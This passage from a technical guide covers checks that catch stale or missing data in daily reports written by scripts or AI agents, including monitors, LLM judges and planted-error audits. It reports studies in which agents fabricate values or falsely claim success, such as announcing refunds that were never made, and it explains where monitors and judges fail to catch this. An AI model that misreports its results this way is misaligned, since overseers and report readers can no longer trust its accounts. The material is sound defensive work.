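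## Checks on the data before the report is written

A program applies a rule the same way every morning, so it can take over some of the checking that readers stop doing. The best time to apply such rules is after the data has arrived and before a script or an agent writes anything. At that point the data still includes a figure and a date for each warehouse, which are lost once the program adds up the total.

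### A limit on age

The simplest protection against stale data is a maximum age. The program calculates each figure's age from its as-of time and stops the report if any figure is older than the limit.

Suppose the warehouse feeds should update every hour and the age limit for a figure is three hours, which allows for a couple of late updates. One feed freezes just after the 07:00 report on day 0. At 07:00 on day 1 its figure is 24 hours old, so the program stops the report. The figure is only 60 units too high, and the managers learn of the fault 33 days before the shelves are empty. If the feed had frozen two hours before a report, that report would still have gone out, with an error of about 5 units.

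The program has to check the date of the oldest figure in the total. If it checks only the latest date in the table, it finds fresh data from four warehouses and lets the report through. For this reason, Singh and colleagues dated each answer in the ChurnBench simulation by the oldest stored record behind it. The program should also reject figures with no date or a date in the future. In the Quakebot case, the 1925 earthquake was dated eight years in the future, so its age was negative and would have passed any maximum age limit.

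Singh and colleagues recommend setting time limits from measured rates of change, because people's sense of which data is important is a poor guide. If a price changes at random about once every 70 days and the company accepts a 2% chance that a reported price is out of date, the limit should be about 1.4 days.

### Dates that every run rewrites

An age limit works only if the date records when the count was taken. If a program copies the stock table every hour and resets `updated_at` each time, the frozen count of 2,000 has a date less than an hour old at 07:00 each morning. The report then passes the three-hour limit every day, even after the warehouse runs out of stock.

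Routine maintenance can also make a table look recently updated when no value in it has changed. *Zero-Scan Data Quality* (2026) describes a monitoring system that reads the records a large data store keeps about its tables, such as the time of the last write, without reading the data itself. Its operators found that sorting and compaction, which merges small files into larger ones, registered as changes to the data.

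The best fix is a separate field, such as `counted_at`, which the warehouse's own system fills in and no later program may change. If the source doesn't supply one, the program needs a check that doesn't use dates.

### Values that repeat too often

A frozen figure stays the same even when its date is updated. The program can detect this by keeping the last few values of each field and raising an alarm after too many repeats in a row.

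Suppose a working warehouse's stock figure has a 30% chance of matching the previous day's. If the days are independent, the chance of four repeats in a row is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. A check that flags four repeats would raise about 0.8 false alarms a day in a report with 100 such fields. Waiting for six repeats reduces this to about 0.07 a day, or about one every two weeks.

Waiting for six repeats instead of four lets more wrong reports out. The frozen feed reaches its sixth repeat on day 6, after five wrong reports, compared with three under the four-repeat rule. If one fault occurs for every 200 good reports, 2.4% of reports would be wrong under the six-repeat rule and 1.5% under the four-repeat rule.

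The right number of repeats varies a great deal from field to field. These are the numbers that keep false alarms at or below 0.1 a day over 100 fields:

| Chance that the value normally repeats | Repeats needed before an alarm |
|---|---|
| 5% | 3 |
| 30% | 6 |
| 60% | 14 |
| 90% | 66 |

The test is therefore nearly useless for a product that rarely sells. Stock figures also repeat when a warehouse closes at weekends, so the program should count only working days. It should also test each warehouse separately, because if one warehouse's figure stops updating, the other four still change the total.

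Counting repeated values across many fields at once can reveal a fault on its first day. NASA's data for October 2008 contained 90 repeated temperatures, compared with about 16 in a typical year. If stations repeat independently, that count was more than 18 standard deviations above normal.

A wrong value that keeps moving passes the test, as the Royal Majesty's estimated positions did.

### Counting the records

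A count check compares the number of records with the number the report should have. For the five warehouses, that number is known exactly. *Auto-Validate by-History* (Tu, He and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example of a table that has always had 50 rows, one for each US state, so an output of 10 rows almost certainly means a fault. Checking against a list of names is safer than counting, because the count would still be five if one warehouse were missing and another were listed twice.

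When an API sends its results in pages, it often also gives the total number of records. The program should count the records it received and stop if it has fewer than that total. If the API gives no total, a result of exactly 100 or 1,000 records is suspicious, and the program should request another page to check for more. Neither test helps if the API's own total leaves records out.

The same comparison works between two steps of a process. If one program sends 1,000 records and the next one receives 900, something went wrong between them. Comparing record counts could have revealed on the first day that rows were missing from England's COVID-19 spreadsheet. *Towards Next Generation Data Engineering Pipelines* (2025) proposes comparing summaries of the data from before and after processing, since the full data is often too large to compare.

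Many counts have no exact right value, but they can be checked against earlier counts. *Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification* (Schelter, Lange and colleagues, 2018) describes an Amazon system in which programmers write rules for data as short statements. In its example, a rule gives a warning if the number of new records is more than three standard deviations from its earlier average, and an error if it is more than four away. If a company received an average of 400 orders a day, with a standard deviation of 20, a count below 340 would give a warning and a count below 320 would give an error.

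A loss of 100 orders leaves about 300 and stands out. A loss of 20 leaves about 380, and about 16% of normal days have a count that low. If daily counts follow a bell curve, the chances of a warning for a low count are:

| Orders lost | Typical count received | Chance of a warning that day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 380 | 2% |
| 60 | 340 | 50% |
| 100 | 300 | 98% |

Averaging makes a small, continuing loss easier to find. The average of nine days' counts has a standard deviation of about 6.7, so a steady loss of 20 orders a day puts it three standard deviations below normal.

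Many systems calculate the normal range from recent days, so an alarm can stop while the fault continues. Suppose a program uses the last seven days, which average 400 orders with a standard deviation of 20, and then 100 orders a day start to go missing. The first day's count of 300 is five standard deviations below average and raises an alarm. On the second day, that 300 is one of the seven days used, which lowers the average to about 386 and doubles the standard deviation to about 40. Another count of 300 is then only about two standard deviations low and raises no alarm. The program should therefore leave out days that raised an alarm until somebody has explained them.

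A count also can't show whether the records are right. *Zero-Scan Data Quality* reports an incident in which an old program began writing invalid data to an important table. It marked every record as inactive and dropped about 3% of the rows, which affected 17 other applications and reports to customers. A 3% loss would go unnoticed in the order counts above, but a rule on the share of inactive records would have caught the jump to 100% immediately.

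The company's review of the incident noted that there were "no data freshness alerts configured". The paper claims that tracking when each table changes would have revealed the fault within minutes, but nobody tested this. A limit on the table's age would probably have missed the fault on its own, because each bad write gave the table a new date.

### Missing values and zeros

A program should never turn a missing number into a zero. The line of Python that added up the stock used `or 0` to avoid a crash, and this version stops instead:

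```python
for row in data:
    if row.get("units") is None:
        raise ValueError(f"No stock figure for {row['warehouse']}")
total = sum(row["units"] for row in data)
```

Checking that the `units` field contains a number stops the report if the value is null or the field's name has changed to `units_on_hand`. An empty warehouse still passes, because its value is 0.

Some fields should be empty for some records. Schelter and colleagues point out that a notebook computer has no shoe size, so a rule for a product catalogue can require a shoe size only when the product is a shoe. Their system can also suggest rules, for example that a field must never be empty if it has no gaps in a sample of the data. They leave the final choice to a person because the pattern may not hold in future data.

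Some programs replace a missing value with −1 or an empty string before the data is checked. A required-field check accepts these placeholders unless another rule excludes them. The meaning of a value can also change. Tu and colleagues cite a case at Google in which a program that recorded the age of web pages in days switched to hours, so a 30-day-old page got an age of 720. A required-field check would accept either number, but a rule on the usual range might have caught the change.

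### A second source

The stock figure can also be compared with records from another source. A warehouse's stock should equal the last count plus deliveries, minus shipments. With 60 units leaving each day, the calculated stock is 1,940 on day 1 and 1,880 on day 2, while the frozen feed still shows 2,000. If breakages and late paperwork normally cause differences of up to 100 units, the 120-unit difference on day 2 exceeds that limit.

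The shipping records must reach the report by another route. If they come through the frozen feed, the program receives no new shipping records either. It then calculates 2,000 + 0 − 0 = 2,000 and records a match.

In an example from Schelter and colleagues, a program checks a video service's viewing records against an outside source. It looks up how many films exist in another system and rejects the records if they name more titles than that. This catches invented or misspelled titles, but records with half of the films missing would pass.

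When two sources differ, somebody has to investigate which one is wrong. Comparing sources also costs more than the other checks, because the company has to maintain a second source and the program that compares them.

### Questions with known answers

A program can run a database query whose correct result is already known, such as how many units the warehouses received in September of last year. If the result is different, the program may have lost access to some records, connected to the wrong database, or received only part of the result.

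Checking last September's figure against its known value can't detect a frozen feed, because the figure is the same in an old copy of the data as in a new one. Detecting old data requires a check whose correct answer changes as new data arrives.

The company could set up a test product at each warehouse and have the warehouse's own computer set that product's stock count to the day of the month each day. If the report program reads a count of 2 on 7 October, the data is five days old, regardless of the date on the record. The changing codes that Chen and colleagues put in their web pages worked the same way.

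The test product's number must be set at the warehouse, because if the central database sets it, the number will be up to date even while the feed is frozen. The test product can't detect a fault that affects only the real products, such as a broken scanner. The program also has to leave the test product out of the total.

### An alarm for a run that never arrives

None of these checks works if the report program doesn't start. A second program on a different machine can wait for a message from the report program and alert somebody if none has arrived by 07:15. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the handle that stops a train when the driver lets go.

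If the report program sends its message only after delivering the report, the alarm catches crashes and most delivery faults as well as runs that never started. But the alarm works only for jobs on its list. Wu, who forgot to add a daily job to his scheduler, might also have forgotten to add it to the alarm program.

The alarm can be more precise if the message includes the period the run covered. *Building a Media Ecosystem Observatory from Scratch* (2025) describes a system that collects material from media sites and records the time intervals each run covered. If a date range is missing or incomplete, which can happen even when every run starts on time, the system marks it so that a later run can collect it.

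### What each check finds in the frozen feed

There are two ways for the warehouse figure to freeze. The warehouse may stop sending data, so that the database keeps the last figure with its old date, or it may go on sending the same figure with a new date each hour. With the limits used above, the first report that each check would stop is:

| Check | Warehouse stops sending | Warehouse resends the old figure with a new date |
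|---|---|---|
| Maximum age of three hours | Day 1 | Never |
| Six repeated values | Day 6 | Day 6 |
| Number of warehouses | Never | Never |
| Required fields | Never | Never |
| Stock worked out from separate shipping records | Day 2 | Day 2 |
| Known answer that stays the same | Never | Never |
| Test product that changes daily | Day 1 | Day 1 |
| Alarm if the report doesn't run | Never | Never |

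The checks that miss the problem here are still worth having, since most take little effort and would catch a missing warehouse or a renamed field on the first day. An alarm for missing hourly deliveries from the warehouse would work better than the age limit in the first column, because it could alert somebody on day 0.

### Systems that write and run the rules

Large technology companies have built programs to run checks like these on thousands of tables. Amazon's Deequ lets programmers write what Schelter and colleagues call "unit tests" for data. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) argues that errors in the data can cancel out any gain from a better machine-learning method, so companies should treat data as a production asset. Google's validation tool compares each new batch of data with a description of what it should contain and with earlier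 batches.

Someone still has to choose the rules for every column. Tu and colleagues tried to automate this for jobs that run daily or hourly. Their program uses earlier runs to estimate how often each possible rule would raise a false alarm and how many artificial faults it would catch. It then adds the rules that catch the most new faults per expected false alarm, until the expected false alarms reach a fixed limit.

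They tested it on 2,000 columns of real data, each with 60 consecutive runs, and compared it with more than 20 other methods. With their recommended settings, Deequ and Google's tool had high precision (most of their alarms pointed to real faults) but low recall (they missed many of the faults). The new program did better overall than every other method.

These results are weaker evidence about silent failures than they seem. Few documented faults were available for testing, so the researchers measured recall by replacing a day's data with a similar column from elsewhere or by adding common errors. To measure precision, they counted every alarm on the original data as false, assuming that engineers had already caught and fixed any real faults. They found no problems in a sample they checked by hand, but the assumption rules out silent failures, which engineers by definition have not caught.

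A frozen column is also a hard case for any method that looks for unusual change. One of Google's example rules requires the values in a column to differ from the previous batch by no more than 1%. If the feed is frozen, the difference is zero, and the column passes perfectly. The general form of the rule in Tu and colleagues' paper has a lower limit as well as an upper one:

**lower limit ≤ difference from the last batch ≤ upper limit**

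If the lower limit is above zero, the rule becomes a repeated-value test. In the published example it is zero.

No study here measured how often these checks catch stale feeds in daily use, but interviews and group discussions with engineers show that the problem is familiar. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) reports that faulty data was the main kind of failure in six of seven sessions with practitioners, one of whom said, "The data didn't get refreshed." In *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026), one practitioner's system alerts engineers whenever data is missing from a production feed, but the practitioners did not think automatic monitoring was enough on its own. Another practitioner handles sensitive client data and can't store any of it, which would rule out checks that need yesterday's values.

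### False alarms

People stop paying attention to checks that are often wrong. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) reports that engineers at Meta used to get an alert when the share of filled-in values in a column fell by more than 30%. So many of these alerts were false alarms that the engineers silenced them and eventually abandoned the method. Some got better results by adjusting the limit for each column, but this took too much work.

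Meta's problem arose partly because the Instagram datasets in the study had at least 20,000 columns each. If values follow a bell curve, a rule that allows three standard deviations either way raises a false alarm about 0.27% of the time. Checked daily, 20,000 columns would produce about 54 false alarms a day, and five warehouse figures would produce about one every ten or eleven weeks.

Even a small report can have more false alarms than real ones, because faults are rare. If a fault starts on 0.5% of mornings and the checks catch every one but also raise a false alarm on 1% of mornings, about two in three alarms are false.

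Shankar and colleagues reduced false alarms by grouping columns that tend to change together and raising an alarm only when a whole group looked unusual. Their method was on average 2.1 times as precise as an earlier one when both were set to catch at least 90% of failures. The ratio was 2.9 in one dataset and 1.3 in the other. Each dataset covered only about a month, so it contained few failures. They counted a day as a failure only if a machine-learning model performed badly, so wrong figures that did the model no harm didn't count.

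A company with one morning report could also group its alarms by feed. If 30 figures come from a feed that has stopped updating, one alarm for the feed is more useful than a separate alarm for each figure.

### Turning hidden faults into visible errors

When a check fails, a script can simply stop. With an agent there is another option, which is to change the response before the language model receives it. Suppose the wrapper between the agent and the database gets this:

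```json
{"status": "ok", "data": {"warehouse": "C", "units": 2000,
                          "counted_at": "2026-10-02T06:00"}}
```

It finds that the count is five days old and passes on this instead:

```json
{"status": "error",
 "reason": "Stock count for warehouse C is 5 days old. The limit is 3 hours."}
```

The wrapper has turned the stale value from an unsignalled failure into a signalled one. Sethi and colleagues propose this as future work. In their main experiment, the model was honest whenever the tool reported an error, so they expect this to reduce dishonest answers without any change to the model.

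The reasoning is plausible because, after the conversion, the model no longer has to detect the problem and has no number to repeat. Removing the number probably matters, since models in that experiment almost never passed on a doubtful value with a warning.

But Sethi and colleagues did not test the conversion. Their signalled failures were server errors and timeouts, which a model may treat differently from a message about an old stock count. Their tools were also stand-ins that always returned the same prepared response.

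Kaynar and colleagues replaced misleading partial data with a message that the data was unavailable, which cut the fabrication rate from 35.2% to 16.0%. However, the researchers wrote that message themselves, so no check had to detect that the data was incomplete.

A real wrapper can convert only the faults that its checks detect. If *c* is the share it detects, *s* the fabrication rate after a signalled failure and *u* the rate after an unsignalled one, then:

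**fabrication rate = *c* × *s* + (1 − *c*) × *u***

With Kaynar and colleagues' rates, the result is about 20% if the checks detect 80% of faults and stays at 35% if they detect none. A frozen value with a rewritten date would pass an age check in the wrapper, as it does in a script, and the model would receive the figure 2,000 marked as a success.

Sethi and colleagues did test an instruction to state whether the retrieval had worked, which needs no separate checks. But the model has to detect the fault from the response it receives, and the number 2,000 contains no sign that it is old.

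The company also has to decide how much of the report to stop. Meta's engineers had to make a similar tradeoff, since blocking new data too often left their models outdated and blocking it too rarely broke them. For the stock report, a program could print the four good figures and replace the fifth with a fixed line such as "Warehouse C: no current count, last counted 2 October". It should also leave out the company total, because readers would mistake a sum of four warehouses under the usual heading for the full total.

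## Checks on the finished report and on the checkers

Rules for incoming data catch only the faults somebody thought of, so some wrong figures will still reach the report. A company can check again after the script or agent has written the report. It also needs to know whether its checks still work and whether its readers would notice an error.

### Comparing the answer with the data

Kaynar and colleagues repeated their experiment on broken tool calls with a monitor watching the agent. The monitor combines ordinary code with a second language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was stronger than any of the agents. Once an error appears in a run, this model reviews each further step and can send the agent advice, such as to stop repeating a call that will never work. When the agent submits its final answer, the monitor checks it in up to four stages:

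1. Code picks out the main values in the answer and rejects the answer if none of them appears in anything the tools returned.
2. If the answer contains no value to check, the code asks the agent to state its result again.
3. If the task was a sum, an average or a count, the code recalculates it from the rows the agent retrieved and rejects an answer that doesn't match.
4. The language model checks whether the agent has answered a different question from the one in the task.

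The code recalculates before rejecting an answer for containing unknown values, because a correct total often isn't in the original rows. The agent may revise a rejected answer once, so a mistaken rejection doesn't necessarily spoil a correct answer.

With the monitor, fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs, and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. But the monitor required an average of 6.4 extra model calls per run, compared with the agent's own 11 steps. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced fewer fabrications with the monitor (down 6.9 percentage points) but also fewer correct answers (down 5.7).

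With partial data, fabrications fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and without the fourth stage they didn't fall at all. The monitor's language model runs only after an error, and a response with missing rows contains no error, so in 224 of the 324 runs the monitor never acted. When it did check an answer, it compared the answer with the data the agent had received. In the revenue example, code that adds up the rows the agent received gets the same $32,000, because it doesn't have the missing rows either.

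A daily report needs a stricter version of the first stage. That stage passes an answer if at least one of its main values appears in the data, so a report with 30 figures could pass with 29 invented ones. Code could trace every figure in the report to a field in the data or to a calculation. That would catch an agent that swapped two digits or made up a figure for a missing warehouse. It wouldn't catch a false explanation, such as one that cites a dry week that never happened, because there is no number to trace.

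### A line for admitting failure

Sethi and colleagues got a larger improvement from a change to the instructions. They required the model to start its answer with one of these two lines:

```
retrieval_status: OK
retrieval_status: FAILED
```

The instruction lists what counts as a failure, including errors, empty results, redacted or unreadable values, and data of the wrong shape. Dishonest answers, which gave an unsupported value or a false excuse, fell from 97 of 688 to 6. Two milder instructions, which told the model to verify the data but gave it no set way to declare a failure, helped less:

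| Instruction to the model | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| Base the answer on the value the tool returned | 14.10% |
| The same, and verify the data | 6.54% |
| Verify the data (replacing the original instruction) | 4.51% |
| The original instruction and the status line | 0.87% |

Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model needs an approved alternative to answering. That is plausible, but the status line came with a list of faults that closely matches those in the test, so some of the improvement may come from the list.

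The line worked less well with the standard prompts of real toolkits for building agents. On the portion of the test reserved for this comparison, the dishonest share fell from 28.3% to 6.1% with CrewAI's prompt, from 13.4% to 3.6% with LlamaIndex's, and from 12.1% to 5.8% with smolagents'.

A program can also read the line and hold back the report when the line declares a failure. Over 99% of the answers that declared a failure were honest. When the model left the line out, nearly half of its answers were fabrications, so the program should treat a missing line as a failure too.

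The experiment can't show how often the model would write FAILED about good data, because none of the tools ever returned good data. A model that wrote FAILED every time would have scored perfectly. A company that wants to use the line should first test it on a few weeks of data it knows to be good.

### Why instructions don't find missing rows

Kaynar and colleagues also tried an instruction. They told their agents to report unavailable data and never to make up a value that no tool had returned:

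| Fault | Fabrication without the instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Permission denied | 15% | 6% |
| Login required | 13% | 7% |
| Network error | 14% | 10% |
| Partial data | 38% | 40% |
| All faults | 17.3% | 13.7% |

The instruction helped agents that could detect they had no data. An agent with only half of the revenue rows can follow it exactly and still report an incomplete total of $32,000, because every number it adds came from a tool.

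The status line probably has the same limit. The text "[REDACTED]" marks a value as unusable, so the model only has to choose how to report it. If the model receives five complete rows out of ten, nothing in them shows that the rest are missing, and it would most likely write OK. Neither team tested the status line on this kind of data.

A line that gives two numbers to compare would be more useful:

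```
rows_received: 5
rows_expected: 10
```

The program that runs the count check on the incoming data should fill in both numbers, because an agent that overlooks missing rows may also miscount them.

Wu also relies partly on instructions. After the invented "platform crisis", he told his models not to make up facts and banned particular phrases from past incidents. The kinds of claim he targeted, such as long chains of cause and effect, became 53 to 92% less common in one job. This measures the digests' wording, and a digest without the banned phrases can still be false. He considers such instructions the last layer of defence. The fix for the invented crisis was a tiny change that sent the job's error messages to a separate output channel, so they no longer ended up among the results.

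### Asking another model

An LLM judge is a language model that decides whether another model's work is correct. It is attractive for checking reports because nobody has to write rules for it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested how well such judges detect agents that falsely claim success.

One study used 9,876 recorded runs from a public test called tau2-bench, in which agents do customer service for a simulated airline, shop and telephone company. The simulation's database shows what each agent did. In 1,730 runs the agent failed, and in 616 of those it told the customer the job was done, for instance by announcing a refund that was not in the database.

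Advani scored each method by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the method rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

None of the five judges scored above 0.65 with any prompt, even when the prompt included the full task specification. A much simpler program scored about 0.83 on tasks that weren't in its training data. It was trained on labelled examples to recognize words and word pairs typical of false successes, and it takes about a millisecond per run.

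Confident language seems to have raised the judges' ratings. Advani compared runs where the agent reported completion with runs where it reported failure. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated the confident runs 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completion, regardless of the real outcome. The best judge improved only from 0.58 to 0.64 when Advani removed the agent's closing message.

Some of his other comparisons are weaker than they look. When each method flags the most suspicious 10% of runs, the word-based program finds 72% of the false successes and the best judge finds 13%. But the published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the program's test runs and nearly half of the judge's, so even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of runs would find little more than a fifth of them. The AUROC scores are a fairer comparison because they don't depend on the proportion of false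 successes.

In a second test, with coding agents, every run compared had failed, and the methods had to separate agents that claimed success from agents that admitted failure. The judges scored at most 0.54 and the program scored 0.95, but a judge that correctly rated every run as a failure would have scored 0.5.

Few companies could use the word-based program on a daily report. Half of the runs it flagged were false alarms, and its AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70 when Advani trained it on the airline and tested it on the shop, or the reverse. Recovering most of the lost accuracy took 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting. If a daily report has one fault per 200 runs, collecting 50 different faults would take more than 27 years.

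Advani's judges were models from 2025 or earlier, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer ones may do better, but they would still need something to compare the report with. In an early version of Kaynar and colleagues' monitor, a language model decided by itself whether to reject an answer, and it rejected 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones. When the same researchers gave two models the right answers and asked them to grade the runs, the models agreed with each other 94% of the time. But the reader of a stock report doesn't know how many units are in the warehouses, so they can't give a model the right answer.

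A language model used as a judge can still find reports that look odd. Wu uses one to criticise each day's digests, and it has found real faults, including a fabrication. It also wrongly flagged a message as cut off, because the program running it had shown it only a sample of the text.

### Checking what happened

In Advani's telephone-company tasks, only 3% of failures were false claims of success, compared with nearly half in the airline and shop tasks. The simulated customer in the telephone tasks could check the state of the phone service, which may explain the lower rate. This is weak evidence, because there were only 15 false successes and the tasks differed in other ways.

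One developer tested an independent check on an agent that operates a web browser. The developer chose four tasks, such as logging in and deleting items until one was left, and ran each 20 times with two different models. Before each run, the developer set a condition that the final page had to meet and hid it from the agent. After the agent stopped, a separate program checked whether the page met the condition.

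In 91 of the 160 runs, the agent claimed success although the page showed that it had failed. It did not report a failure in any run, so someone reading only its messages would not have known about any of the failures.

The check exposed every false claim partly because the developer defined a false claim as one that disagreed with the check. A failure that the check didn't cover would have counted as a success. The models were also fairly small, and nobody else has repeated the test. In a separate test, the developer cut off the login session halfway through a task, and one of the models reported the problem honestly in 18 of 20 runs. As in the experiments with faulty data, a fault that the agent could easily see led to an honest answer.

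A program can easily check some outcomes of a scheduled report. It can look in the managers' chat channel to confirm that the message arrived, or open the file to confirm that it has a line for each warehouse. The most important outcome is whether the stock figure is correct, and checking that means counting the stock on the shelves.

### Auditing the calculation

*Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes checking how an agent got its answer. Suppose a manager asks which region had the highest average revenue per active customer last quarter, excluding trial accounts. The agent may compare total revenue instead, or leave the trial accounts in, and the region it names would still look like a correct answer.

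Under the proposal, the agent first writes a structured record of what it intends to calculate, including the tables, filters, grouping and formula. A program then checks that the database query matches this record, uses fields that exist, and gives the same result when repeated on the same data. The program also checks that the written answer follows from the result.

In a trial, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 100 database questions under each of three prompts. It got 66 of the 300 answers right, but 35 of those 66 came from a calculation that failed the checks. Some of those 35 calculations were probably valid, because the checking program can reject a valid query written in an unusual way. The trial produced too few correct answers to show which prompt worked best.

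A wrong calculation that happens to give the right answer matters more in a daily report than in a one-off question, because it will run again the next day. A query that doesn't exclude closed warehouses gives the right total until the company closes one. Daily reports are also easier to audit, because a company with one morning report has to write only one known correct query, while the trial needed one for each question.

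Dutta and Moharir say that a valid calculation doesn't guarantee complete data. With the frozen warehouse feed, the agent adds up the right five fields correctly, so the audit would pass every morning.

### Breaking the checks on purpose

Wu found that 67 of his governance checks had been doing nothing for months. The program that ran them looked for each check's code in one field, but these 67 had their code in a field with a different name. The program found no code, ran nothing and recorded a pass. The stock report made the same mistake when it added zero for a missing `units` field.

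He found out because he had started testing each new check. He deliberately breaks the rule it enforces, confirms that the check fails, and then undoes the change. One new check did not fail, and looking for the reason led him to the other 67. These tests also exposed checks that searched the code for a certain phrase and found it in their own text.

The developer of the browser test made a similar error. A script meant to confirm a pattern among the failed runs did not check the successful ones, so it could only print 100%.

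For the stock report, a programmer could plant these faults in a copy of the data, so that no false report goes out:

| Planted fault | What should stop the report or raise an alarm |
|---|---|
| Move one warehouse's count date back by five days | Age limit |
| Delete one warehouse | List of expected warehouses |
| Rename the `units` field | Required-field check |
| Repeat one figure for six days with new dates | Repeated-value check |
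| Prevent the report program from starting | Alarm for a missing run |

The exercise is worth repeating after every software change, since a change can disable a check as easily as it can break the report.

Sabotage tests a system only against faults that somebody can imagine. Wu once tried 16 ways of breaking his system, ten based on past incidents and six on suspected weak spots. The system missed some at first and caught all 16 only after he added checks for those. Finding such gaps is a good reason to do the exercise, but the final result is little evidence that the system would catch other faults.

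Alarms also need to be checked. When Wu's message gateway was down for nine hours, a quiet-hours setting blocked the emergency alerts, another program only wrote a warning in a log, and a restart program reported success without checking whether the gateway was working. He now requires alarms to be sent through a different system from the one they monitor.

Each added check can itself go wrong. One of Wu's programs compared the list of jobs with the actual schedule and corrected any differences. A fault in it put duplicate entries in the schedule three times before he restricted it to reporting differences. He now tries to retire an old mechanism before he adds a new one. He says that incidents became less frequent after that, but he does not claim that this was the cause.

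### Planting errors for people to find

A seeded error is a known mistake that someone plants to test whether a checker catches it. Airports have used the idea for years, because security officers almost never see a real bomb. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. The officer gets feedback on whether they caught the inserted item, and the airport records the result. At many airports, EU rules require officers who score below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

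Officers at the airport in the study caught 88% of the planted items, and earlier studies found about 80 to 90%. The rate for real weapons could be lower, because an officer who learns to spot bad image editing can score well without getting better at finding weapons. When 51 officers rated 600 of the planted images, they judged that 34% had a visible flaw, such as a gun that passed through the heel of a shoe, or showed a scene that made no sense, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

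It is also uncertain whether planted items make people better at finding real ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven methods Wolfe and colleagues tried to help people find rare targets, including slower responses and a second searcher. The only method that worked was mixing in short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also increased false alarms. In an experiment modelled on breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image.

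The case for planted errors as a measurement is stronger. Planted errors give an estimate of the share of faults that a reader catches, which the code-review records lacked. The share of faulty reports then follows:

**share of reports that are wrong = share in which the reader finds a real error / share of planted errors the reader catches**

If a reader catches 40% of planted errors and finds real errors in 5.6% of reports, about 14% of the reports were wrong and she missed the errors in 8.4%. This estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. If she catches only 20% of real errors, 28% of the reports were wrong. Last week's true figure with today's date would therefore be a much better planted error than a stock figure of −2,000, which is too easy to spot.

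Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors in the output of AI agents, and giving people who miss them a break, a different task or more training. They also suggest testing the agent itself, for example by asking it to summarise a deleted file. For the stock report, a programmer could ask the agent how much stock is in a warehouse that doesn't exist. They warn that managers could use records of who misses the planted errors to watch their staff, and that people who know how they are scored may work to improve their score instead of their checking. They argue for these methods but don't test them.

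Another risk of planting an error in a live report is that somebody may order stock because of it. The company should plant an error only when it can correct the figure before anyone acts on it. Otherwise it should use practice reports, though readers may examine these more carefully than real ones.

### Random audits

An audit compares a few figures with the real world, such as by counting the units on a shelf. Suppose one of a report's 200 figures has frozen, and an employee checks five at random each morning. The chance of picking the frozen one is 5/200, or 2.5% a day, so the average wait is 1/0.025 = 40 days. Half of such faults would be found within 28 days, but one in ten would last more than 91. If the employee recognised the fault only half of the times they checked the frozen figure, the average wait would double to 80 days.

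Checking the 200 figures in a fixed order is better. It takes 40 days to reach all of them, so a fault lasts about 20 days on average and never more than 40.

Sorting by age is far quicker for frozen figures. If every working feed sends a new count at least once every three days, then from day 4 at the latest the frozen figure is the oldest of the 200 and at the top of the list. The drawback is that an employee who checks only the oldest figures will never reach a wrong figure with a recent date, such as one in the wrong unit. Splitting the five daily checks avoids this:

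| Figures checked each day | Frozen figure found | Wrong figure with a recent date found |
|---|---|---|
| Five at random | After 40 days on average | After 40 days on average |
| Five in a fixed order | After about 20 days on average | After about 20 days on average |
| The five oldest | By day 4 | Never |
| The two oldest and three in a fixed order | By day 4 | After about 34 days on average |

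If a daily report develops one fault per 200 good reports and each fault lasts 40 days, about 17% of reports contain a wrong figure. Shortening each fault to four days reduces this to 2%.

Each figure's age must be measured from its last real count. If each run rewrites the dates, the employee can sort by how long each value has stayed the same, but slow-selling products will then fill the top of the list. With 30 of them, an employee checking five figures a day would take six days to get through them and would reach the frozen figure on about the seventh, provided that each figure moves to the bottom once checked.

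Audits of whole reports can also show how often the reports are wrong. Mitchell and colleagues suggest re-examining past decisions, and a company could likewise pick old reports at random and compare them with later stock counts. If all *n* reports checked are correct, a common rule of thumb gives 3/*n* as the highest error rate still reasonably likely. Thirty correct reports are therefore consistent with an error rate of up to 10%, and 300 with a rate of up to 1%. The reports should come from many different months, because thirty consecutive reports may all depend on the same working feed and provide little more evidence than one.

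### What to print at the top of the report

Readers can help with the checking if the report gives them something to check. The header of the stock report on 7 October might look like this:

```
STOCK REPORT, 7 October 2026, 07:00          INCOMPLETE

Warehouses with a current count:   4 of 5
Oldest count used:                 7 October, 06:00
Product records received:          384 of 384 (A, B, D, E)
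Missing:                           Warehouse C (last count 2 October, 06:00)
Company total:                     not calculated
```

The header gives each actual number alongside the expected one because "4 warehouses" means little to a reader who has forgotten that there should be five. The program that ran the checks should also write the header, because an agent that overlooked a missing warehouse would probably write that nothing was missing.

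The report's text should also say when each figure was recorded. "Warehouse C held 2,000 units at 06:00 on 2 October" is still true on 7 October, when "Warehouse C holds 2,000 units" has become false. The dated sentence lets a reader decide whether a five-day-old count is good enough for her purpose, since information about that purpose may not be available to a program.

There is good evidence for the objection that readers will ignore the header. Engineers at Meta silenced alerts that were usually wrong, and the word "Verify" next to every instruction made no difference to the students in Skitka's flight simulation. Mitchell and colleagues describe how people who supervise AI agents stop paying attention to approval requests when there are too many. Readers could easily start to ignore a six-line header that looks almost the same every morning.

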